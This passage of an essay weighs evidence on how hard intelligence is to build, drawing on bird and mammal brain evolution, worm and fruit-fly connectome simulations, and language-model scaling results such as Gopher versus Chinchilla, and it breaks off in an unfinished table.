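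It is uncertain how simple the goals could be without making the AI a worse learner. Language models have learned a great deal from a simple starting objective, predicting text, which suggests that a machine can do without most human instincts. But people wrote that text, and their instincts influenced what they noticed and thought worth writing down. An AI that had to learn directly from the world would need another way to decide what to focus on.

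## Birds and mammals: similar abilities from differently arranged brains

Only mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered sheet in which Mountcastle found his repeated circuit. Yet crows and parrots make tools, store food for later and learn abstract rules about as well as many primates. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, so their brains have had a very long time to diverge. If the two groups reached similar abilities with different designs, then more than one brain design can produce intelligence. Birds are much weaker evidence for this if both groups kept a design that their ancestor already had.

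### Hidden breakfasts and bent wire

*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists toolmaking, planning and causal reasoning among the abilities that researchers have reported in corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. Some of these reports are easier to explain away than others. In 2002 a captive crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She did this in nine of ten valid trials, without training. But researchers reported in 2016 that wild crows of the same species often bend the twigs they use as tools, so Betty may have been applying an old habit to a new material rather than showing insight into how hooks work.

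Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested planning in eight western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it later. For six days, they shut each jay in one of two rooms each morning, alternating between a room with breakfast and a room without it. They then gave the jays whole pine nuts in the evening, with trays in both rooms for hiding them. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. They had never been able to hide food there before, so they could not have been repeating a behavior that had been rewarded.

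The jays might still have preferred to hide food wherever they remembered being hungry. In a follow-up experiment, they got breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other, and they hid more of each food in the room where they would not get it for breakfast. Hunger cannot explain that result, although a general habit of spreading different foods around might.

Parrots have done well on tests of relations between objects. Irene Pepperberg trained a grey parrot called Alex to look at two objects and say whether they shared a colour, a shape or a material. He was right about 80% of the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Penn and colleagues objected that baboons can pass simpler tests only by judging how varied a display looks. Judging variety would not have helped Alex much, because he had to name the property. However, he was only one bird,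 and he had years of training.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a broader comparison, in which eight hand-raised ravens took bird versions of the tests that Herrmann and colleagues gave to toddlers and apes. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving amounts, cause and effect, and social skills, but worse on spatial tasks. The sample was small, and being raised by people may have helped the ravens on social tests that people ran.

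### How a macaw's brain holds as many forebrain neurons as a monkey's

The *pallium* is the outer part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is neocortex, which has six layers. In birds, it consists of clusters of neurons without those layers, and Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *The surprising organisation of avian brains* compares its appearance to "clumps of grey cells". Nineteenth-century anatomists mistook much of this tissue in birds for an enlarged version of the basal ganglia, deeper structures that help to select actions, but neuroscientists now agree that it is pallium. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, one region near the back, the nidopallium caudolaterale, works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is essential for controlling behaviour.

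Birds' abilities once seemed paradoxical because their brains are so small. A macaw's is about the size of a walnut. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues used Herculano-Houzel's method to count the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes corvids. *Bird brains* reports that they found about twice as many neurons as in primate brains of similar size. The birds also had a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. Comparing their figures for the blue-and-yellow macaw with earlier ones for the rhesus monkey shows both differences.

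| | Macaw | Rhesus monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 21 g | 87 g |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 3.1 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Neurons per gram | about 150 million | about 73 million |
| Share of neurons in the pallium (for the monkey, the cerebral cortex) | 61% | 27% |
| Neurons in the pallium | 1.9 billion | 1.7 billion |

The macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter as much as the macaque's but has more neurons in the pallium. It has about twice as many neurons per gram, and the share of them in the pallium is more than twice as large, so it has nearly five times as many pallial neurons per gram.

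Bird neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than those of mammals, perhaps because a flying animal has to keep its weight down. The tight packing also shortens the distance signals have to travel. Birds and mammals also differ in where their neurons are, which is just as important. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports that for every ten neurons in the cerebellum, parrots have 16 in the pallium, songbirds have about ten, and mammals have between two and three.

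These counts make the abilities of birds less surprising, but they don't show that a bird neuron does as much as a monkey neuron. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds need more neurons for the same computation because they lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the mammalian cortex. A macaw also has only about an eighth as many neurons in its pallium as a human has in the cortex. The fact that birds can match monkeys is therefore no evidence that a larger brain of the same design could match a human's.

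### Columns in the sensory areas

Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, looked for order in the clumps of neurons. They shone polarised light through thin slices of pigeon and barn owl brains. Nerve fibres alter this light depending on which way they run, so a stack of slices gives a three-dimensional map of the fibres. The researchers then followed particular connections with a tracer that spreads along individual fibres.

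They found fibres running in two main directions, roughly at right angles, as in the neocortex. Some formed column-like circuits that repeated across the tissue. Others ran sideways, linking neighbouring columns to each other and to distant parts of the forebrain. Birds evidently have long-range connections within the pallium, whatever shape their neurons are.

Each circuit has three main groups of neurons, which correspond to layers of the neocortex: input neurons (layer 4), integrator neurons (layers 2 and 3) and output neurons (layers 5 and 6). Birds have this arrangement in two places, the *hyperpallium*, at the top of the forebrain, and the *dorsal ventricular ridge*, a large mass of tissue beneath it. In both, the three groups form neighbouring clusters of cells.

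Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced connections between two visual areas of the pigeon's pallium. Signals travelled both ways, but mostly from the area nearer the input.

Martin Stacho told Scientific American that the cortex-like layout was a feature of the whole sensory forebrain in most, if not all, birds. Evidence from two species is weak support for a claim about most birds. The layout was absent from the motor areas and from the associative areas, which combine information from several senses and include the bird's counterpart to the prefrontal cortex. Birds therefore seem to plan with tissue that lacks the neocortex's fibre pattern, and their brains most resemble those of mammals in the areas that process sights and sounds.

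### Inherited and convergent similarity

A similarity between two species is *inherited* (biologists call this homology) if both got the feature from a common ancestor, and *convergent* if their ancestors evolved it separately. Stacho and colleagues think the last common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had a version of the sensory circuit, which both groups inherited and modified.

A body part can be inherited in one respect and convergent in another. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on one of the studies that challenge Stacho's view, compares the brain circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The wings contain the same forelimb bones, which both animals inherited from an ancestor that could not fly. Their flying surfaces, feathers in birds and stretched skin in bats,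 evolved separately. A bird's brain might likewise contain inherited cell types in a circuit that evolved separately.

Both explanations predict similar circuits in adult brains, so adult wiring alone can't show which is right. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined how the brains develop and which genes their cells use, to find better evidence.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when each part of the circuit forms. They injected embryos with EdU, which cells build into their DNA as they copy it before dividing. Neurons that form soon after the injection keep this label, so the researchers could tell when different neurons had formed by injecting different embryos on different days and examining the brains later.

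| Circuit | Part of the embryo's pallium it comes from | Order in which its neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | dorsal (upper) | output neurons early, integrators last |
| Chick hyperpallium | dorsal | all three kinds over the same period |
| Chick dorsal ventricular ridge | ventral (lower) | input neurons first |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | dorsal | output neurons first |
| Gecko dorsal ventricular ridge | ventral | input neurons first |

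In mammals, the ventral pallium produces mostly smell areas and part of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The chick's dorsal ventricular ridge therefore grows from different embryonic tissue than the neocortex, and in a different order. The hyperpallium comes from the same embryonic tissue as the neocortex but doesn't develop in the mammalian order either. The gecko results are less certain because they come from eight embryos, too few for a statistical test.

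Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in more than 3,000 early-forming neurons from each species, chick and mouse, and grouped the combined cells. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons consisted almost entirely of cells from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did. The chick excitatory neurons that most closely matched mouse ones lie mostly outside the standard three-station circuit.

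The other two studies also found that birds and mammals have similar inhibitory neurons. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to compare the DNA that controls which genes a cell uses. Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal brain cells were very similar in birds and mammals. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues) compared chickens with mice and reptiles. The animals shared most inhibitory types, but their excitatory types had diverged except in the region of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

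Zaremba and colleagues also found that gene activity in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium (part of the dorsal ventricular ridge) becomes more alike late in development, even though the two regions come from different parts of the embryo. This complicates any argument from resemblance, because if two regions of one brain can converge, so can the circuits of a bird and a mammal.

The case for separate evolution is incomplete. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that circuits inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way in birds and mammals. The cerebellum, which both groups did inherit, supports this assumption, because the same labelling method shows that it forms in a similar order across species. But evolution can sometimes change how a structure develops without changing the finished structure, and the researchers accept that their methods cannot rule out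 a common origin. They add that nobody has confirmed such circuits in fish or found them in amphibians. This is weak evidence for separate evolution, because the circuits could have evolved after the amphibians branched off but before birds and mammals split.

Birds and mammals probably inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor but evolved the arrangement of much of the rest of the brain separately. Their brains are like an in-line and a radial engine, which use many of the same parts in different arrangements.

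### Why an engineer should care how often evolution succeeded

Evolution works by trial and error. If birds and mammals inherited the essential circuit from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once, and that might have been a fluke. Two separate origins would be harder to attribute to luck.

The similar abilities of birds and mammals could be encouraging to someone trying to build intelligence, for either of two reasons. Their brains may compute in different ways, in which case a builder has several workable designs to choose from. Or they may have evolved the same computation independently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues lean towards this second possibility, and speculate that only a few arrangements perform the computation efficiently. There would then be fewer workable designs, but evolution would seem to have a good chance of producing them.

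Human intelligence is a poor guide to the difficulty of the search. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, any civilisation able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer finds.

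Crow intelligence, unlike our own, can count as evidence because we would be here to ask the question even if birds had not evolved it. Suppose that 20 lineages other than ours each had an independent chance of evolving crow-level intelligence. If this were easy, with a 10% chance per lineage, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it were hard, with a chance of one in 1,000, at least one would succeed only 2% of the time. Observing a success would therefore multiply the odds in favour of "easy" by about 44. With 1,000 lineages, however, even the low chance would produce a success 63% of the time, so the observation would tell us little. The calculation also assumes that the lineages did not inherit the hard part from an ancestor they share with us, because an inherited design would not count as a second success.

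Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning follows the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind. A rival approach adds the *Self-Indication Assumption*, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand people come into existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, a person who knows only this, and that they exist, should think both outcomes equally likely. If they add the Self-Indication Assumption, they should think a thousand people 100 times as likely as ten.

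The Self-Indication Assumption, applied to planets, overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Without the assumption, the case for this view has to rely on evidence from animals such as crows, elephants and octopuses.

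### What the common ancestor already had

Birds and mammals evolved similar abilities independently, but this is evidence only about the steps that came after the two lineages separated. Their common ancestor already had neurons, a pallium and probably many of the inhibitory cell types that both groups still use. If any of these required extraordinary luck, comparing birds with mammals would not reveal it.

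Octopuses are more distantly related to humans than birds are. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Both lineages include animals with complex memory and tool use. But this ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and it may also have had less obvious traits that made intelligence easier to evolve. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a common ancestor already had.

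Similar behaviour can also come from designs with different limits. Shulman and Bostrom compare a clever animal to a chess program, which can beat people at chess but would be a bad starting point for a general intelligence. A crow's brain might be equally hard to extend. Ravens have matched apes on a set of tests covering several abilities, which is evidence against their brains being as specialised as a chess program. But no bird has shown that its brain design could support science or technology.

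No other living species has developed advanced technology. This might be because the step from crow or ape to human is very hard, or because the first species to take it prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user, so a civilisation would usually be the only one on its planet even if its level of intelligence were fairly easy to reach. In slides on the same argument, Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step is hard, or our remote ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

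Timing provides a little more evidence about the last step. Shulman and Bostrom borrow a comparison from Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed. Among the successes, the very hard locks all take about the same time on average, and a similar amount of time is left at the end. The Earth may have about a billion years of habitability left, which suggests gaps of roughly that length between the hardest steps in our evolution. It is therefore unlikely that two of these steps fall within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but one could, and that might be enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

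Even if evolution reliably produces a design, engineers may be unable to find it by searching as evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in the world's animals at any time. A simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second (10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹). The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because natural selection acted mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

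## The worm and the fly: copying a nervous system whose wiring is known

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, is a good place to start testing whether a shared design is easy to reproduce. Almost all of these worms are hermaphrodites, and every adult hermaphrodite has the same 302 neurons. Biologists have named each neuron and can find its counterpart in another hermaphrodite, whereas nobody can match individual neurons between two people.

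Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began studying the worm in the 1960s, partly because it was small enough to map completely, according to *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*. They photographed thin slices under an electron microscope and traced the fibres by hand from one slice to the next. The work took more than a decade, and they published the map in 1986. Neuroscientists call such a map of neurons and synapses a *connectome*.

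Forty years later, simulations reproduce only parts of what the worm does. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines the wiring with a model body to look for the pathways that link sensing to movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Without any stimulus, the network settles into a state that favours going forwards, a bias that other researchers have also found. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on simulated animals, called earlier models of the worm's nervous system and behaviour "largely unsatisfying". Zanichelli and colleagues mention a project to simulate the worm's full range of behaviour, whose researchers expect to need thousands of hours of experiments first.

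The main obstacle to simulating the worm is missing biological data, not computing power. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists memory, speed and energy among the barriers to simulating large nervous systems, along with incomplete biological data, but an ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm.

### The same cells with different connections

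Researchers long thought that the connections between neurons, like the neurons themselves, were the same from worm to worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes the connections as "stereotypical from animal to animal". Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues checked this in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021) by mapping the brains of eight genetically identical worms, raised in the same conditions, at ages from hatching to adulthood.

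The overall layout hardly varied. The position and shape of nearly every fibre were set by birth, and fibres that touched at birth generally still touched in the adult. The synapses varied much more. About 43% of the connections in an adult brain were stable from birth, and another 14% grew stronger or weaker with age in the same way in every worm. The remaining 43% followed no consistent pattern, and some worms lacked them.

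These variable connections are mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each against 6.6 for the stable ones, and contain only 16% of all synapses. Connections from motor neurons to muscles vary least. Those of neurons that release chemicals over a wide area vary most, perhaps because these neurons don't need precisely placed synapses. Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the study is a poor guide to how common any particular connection is among adults.

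The worms therefore share a design but not a complete wiring diagram. Someone who traced a single adult's brain would record about 2,000 connections, some 800 of which vary from worm to worm. Since healthy worms can lack these, a simulation probably doesn't need every one of them to behave like a worm. But someone who had traced only one animal couldn't tell which connections to leave out.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

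Unlike the people who copied the Atari chip, neuroscientists who have traced a nervous system's wiring still lack much of what they need to know about how its parts behave.

A connectome does not show directly whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers can often guess from the chemical that a neuron releases, but some neurons release several. In the worm, for example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, yet it excites AIY because it also releases another. The number of synapses is a reasonable guide to a connection's strength, but some synapses have more effect than others. The effect can also change with learning or with the animal's state, so a fly responds differently to the same drop of sugar when it is hungry than when it is full.

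Some signals don't pass through synapses. Neurons release small proteins called *neuropeptides*, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor, so a wiring diagram doesn't show their route.

Each neuron also has its own dynamics, the way its activity changes over time in response to input. Some neurons stay silent until their input reaches a threshold, while others are always active and their activity can be raised or lowered. The same wiring can behave quite differently depending on which kind of neuron is at each point.

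### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured the signals between neurons directly to find out how much these omissions matter. They bred worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

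They then simulated the same experiment, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection, gene activity to work out its sign, and standard assumptions about timing. The simulation had to include the whole network because a signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes. It had some predictive power, as the pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more than the others.

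However, the predictions were poor estimates of how strongly each pair would respond. Randi and colleagues scored them with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every pair the average response. The wiring-based model scored below 0. Many directly connected neurons did not respond to each other, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

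Wrong guesses about strength and sign explain part of the failure. When the researchers adjusted both to fit their measurements, without adding any connections, the predictions improved but were still poor. Signals that travel outside synapses explain another part. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better.

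The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Based on the wiring, three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, should not respond to it. Yet all three responded strongly when RID was stimulated in normal worms, and the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, and they expect the true number to be higher.

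The added genes made the worms sluggish, with an average speed of 0.02 or 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15, so their nervous systems may not have worked quite normally. The simulation may also have done badly because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But the evidence from RID and from the silent pairs with direct connections doesn't depend on any simulation.

The measured responses also predicted, better than the wiring did, how the activity of different neurons rises and falls together in an undisturbed worm. The researchers had not used this shared activity to build the map. Anyone trying to copy a worm may therefore learn more from stimulating its neurons than from tracing another set of fibres. Some newer models still don't use this information. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, for example, omits signals outside synapses from its simulations.

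### Predicting when a fly will eat

Fruit flies have hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet researchers have had more success in predicting what they do. In 2024 a group of laboratories completed the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working model with very simple neurons. Each neuron has a voltage, *v*, and an input, *g*, which change according to two equations:

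d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

In the first equation, the voltage follows the input with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds, and leaks back to its resting level *V*, −52 millivolts, when the input stops. In the second, the input fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to the input of a partner neuron for every excitatory synapse between them, or subtracts the same amount for every inhibitory one.

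A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can follow, the voltage rises by only about a sixth of the input. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 millivolts of input per synapse is the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. The others came from the connectome, from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier work on flies.

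The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled connection strengths. The result therefore depends on the fly's wiring, not just on having a large network of simple neurons.

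In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. The model was right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had the effect. The model found ten of those 14, which is a more telling figure.

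Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% held. Without the large test and its many easy negatives, the figure was 84%. Some of the predictions were surprising. Taste neurons called Ir94e had seemed to attract flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding and that strong sugar would overcome this effect. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model's mistakes fit what a connectome omits. One neuron, Phantom, makes a fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

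The two studies used very different tests, so they don't show that wiring explains neural responses in flies but not in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular neuron would respond, or was needed for a response, in two well-studied fly circuits. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly neurons would respond to one another, for thousands of pairs across most of the worm's head, which is a harder test that the fly model might also fail.

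There may still be a real difference between very small nervous systems and larger ones. Neuropeptides travel by drifting, which works best in a very small animal. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay from 2026, suggested that each neuron in a network of a few hundred has a specialized role, whereas in a larger network individual neurons matter less and the pattern of connections matters more. If so, larger brains might tolerate a rougher copy. Another commenter replied that brains cope well with random errors but not with systematic ones. A tiny dose of LSD changes how a whole human brain behaves, and a copy that left out one kind of chemical signal would have the same error everywhere.

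### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a start-up that wants to emulate brains, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and eating, beside a display of a flickering brain. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that no scientific paper or published code supported the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed information about tastes and dust to the brain model, read the activity of a few chosen neurons and turned it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The company's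 staff set by hand how much a given neuron affected, for example, the speed of a turn. The visual activity in the video had little influence on what the fly did.

A real fly turns such commands into steps using about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's model had none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short list of rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have replaced the model's brain and produced much the same video.

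The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington released an experiment that made a similar point. They put a network based on the worm's connectome into a simulated fly's body. One trainable network converted the body's sensory signals into activity in the worm's neurons, and another converted that activity into movements of the fly's legs. After training, the simulated fly walked. Since worms have no legs, the result shows that realistic walking is not evidence that a simulation contains a working copy of a fly's brain.

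The reviewers thought the experiment proved slightly less than it seemed. A worm crawls by sending rhythmic waves along its body, and its wiring might have supplied a rhythm that the trained networks could use for walking. The researchers suspected a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they had not tried one. A third reviewer asked how the researchers would have known the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it.

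One way to test whether behaviour depends on the wiring is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in a 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer map that includes the nerve cord. Their model has 172,433 neurons, uses the settings of Shiu and colleagues unchanged, and involves no training. Two fixed rules connect it to a simulated body. One turns smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and the other turns motor neuron activity into walking.

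They first tested 15 pathways outside the body against pass marks they had written down in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. One pathway failed because the connectome doesn't record electrical junctions. When a fly escapes from a predator, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump, partly through these junctions. The connectome shows only 13 ordinary synapses at that point, too few to pass the signal on. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the electrical one, the signal got through.

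The model then had to find sources of odour among walls. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, each walked through nine arenas with 32 sources in all.

| Version of the model | Sources reached, average out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Same number of connections per neuron, but with shuffled partners | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 |
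| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The comparison between the first two rows is good evidence that the fly's own wiring guided the search, since both versions had the same body and the same two rules. The third row is weaker evidence about real flies, because the turning rule takes its signal partly from the mushroom body, and removing that would disrupt steering in any case. Under this rule, activating a certain steering neuron also turns the simulated fly away from that neuron's side, whereas it turns a real fly towards it.

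The model's wiring also did not produce distinct responses to different smells. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of a group of neurons that help the fly learn about smells. In the model, an odour activated 68% of them. Different odours activated almost the same neurons, which stayed active after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength before the model could learn to avoid one smell without avoiding others.

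Other groups use the connectome as a starting point for training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, gave an artificial network a fly brain's connections and trained it to move a simulated body. This can show whether a fly's wiring is a good architecture for learning to walk, but not whether the trained network works as a fly does. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but coordination needs substitutes for something missing. So the wiring has been enough for some reflexes and one kind of search, but nobody has reproduced all of a fly's behavior from it.

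### Birds, aeroplanes and complicated brains

Copying a worm means reproducing the animal's own mechanism, including its neuropeptides and electrical junctions, while an engineer building an intelligence can use any mechanism that works. The difficulty of copying a worm therefore doesn't show that building a human-level intelligence is hopeless. The trained networks in *The digital sphinx* produced a fly's walk without a fly's nerve cord, though they had recordings of real flies to imitate.

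The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the complexity, mystery and efficiency of the human brain are "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be hard to build. He says evolution typically produces complicated and efficient things even where a simple, wasteful design would do almost as well for human purposes. For example, engineers are far from being able to make a bird's wing, with feathers and muscles, that folds, flaps and repairs itself, but an aeroplane needs only a rigid wing and an engine. AI might likewise require only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, and our brains would look just as complicated even if that were true.

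The argument has the same form as Grace's about the human range. Suppose that brains would certainly look complicated if intelligence were hard to build, and would look complicated 95% of the time if it were easy. Seeing a complicated brain should then raise a 50% estimate of "hard" only to about 51%. But the conclusion depends on the 95% figure. Flight is a single example that people remember because it worked, so it can't establish how often evolution's complicated designs have simple substitutes.

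Kokotajlo also offers what he calls weak evidence for using the amount of computing a human brain does in a lifetime as a more specific guide to forecasting. The claim about complexity isn't enough to support this, because even if a simple substitute for the brain exists, it might need far more or far less computing than a brain does.

The history of flight also suggests an objection. According to *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms*, the Wright brothers studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built new gliders from the results. They took a principle from birds without copying feathers. They could also see whether a machine flew, and could compare the lift of different wings in a wind tunnel long before anyone left the ground. But researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence that would let them calculate what a new design can do, and they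 disagree about how to measure intelligence in general.

This objection was stronger before language models. Developers can now compare small models by their error in predicting text before they build a large one, somewhat as aircraft designers test designs in a wind tunnel. This is less like having a theory of lift, because developers can't tell from the error which abilities will come with a lower one.

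An aeroplane also does only some of what a bird does. It flies faster and carries more, but it cannot land on a twig, find its own fuel or reproduce, and airlines don't need it to. Similarly, whether the brain's complications matter to an AI developer depends on what the machine is for.

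## Artificial neural networks: separating execution, size and architecture

Developers can measure the effects of execution, size and design separately in artificial neural networks. For example, they can train one architecture at two sizes, or train two networks of the same size on different amounts of text. A comparable experiment on a human brain would require removing neurons and repeating the person's education, which nobody can do.

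Most of the evidence comes from language models. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, nearly all of which are connection weights. Developers count training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly six for each parameter on each token. Developers with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between a larger network and more text.

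### Gopher and Chinchilla

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) described Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two models used about the same training compute.

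They also have nearly the same architecture. Both are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and both have 80 layers, though Chinchilla's layers are half as wide. The researchers changed a few training details too, such as the method of adjusting the weights and the way the model divides text into tokens.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. Chinchilla was the smaller model, so size cannot explain its advantage. The difference is mainly in execution, because Gopher had too little training for its size.

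To decide how to divide the budget, Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 smaller models and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
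- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always tell which word comes next.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these predictions:

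| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
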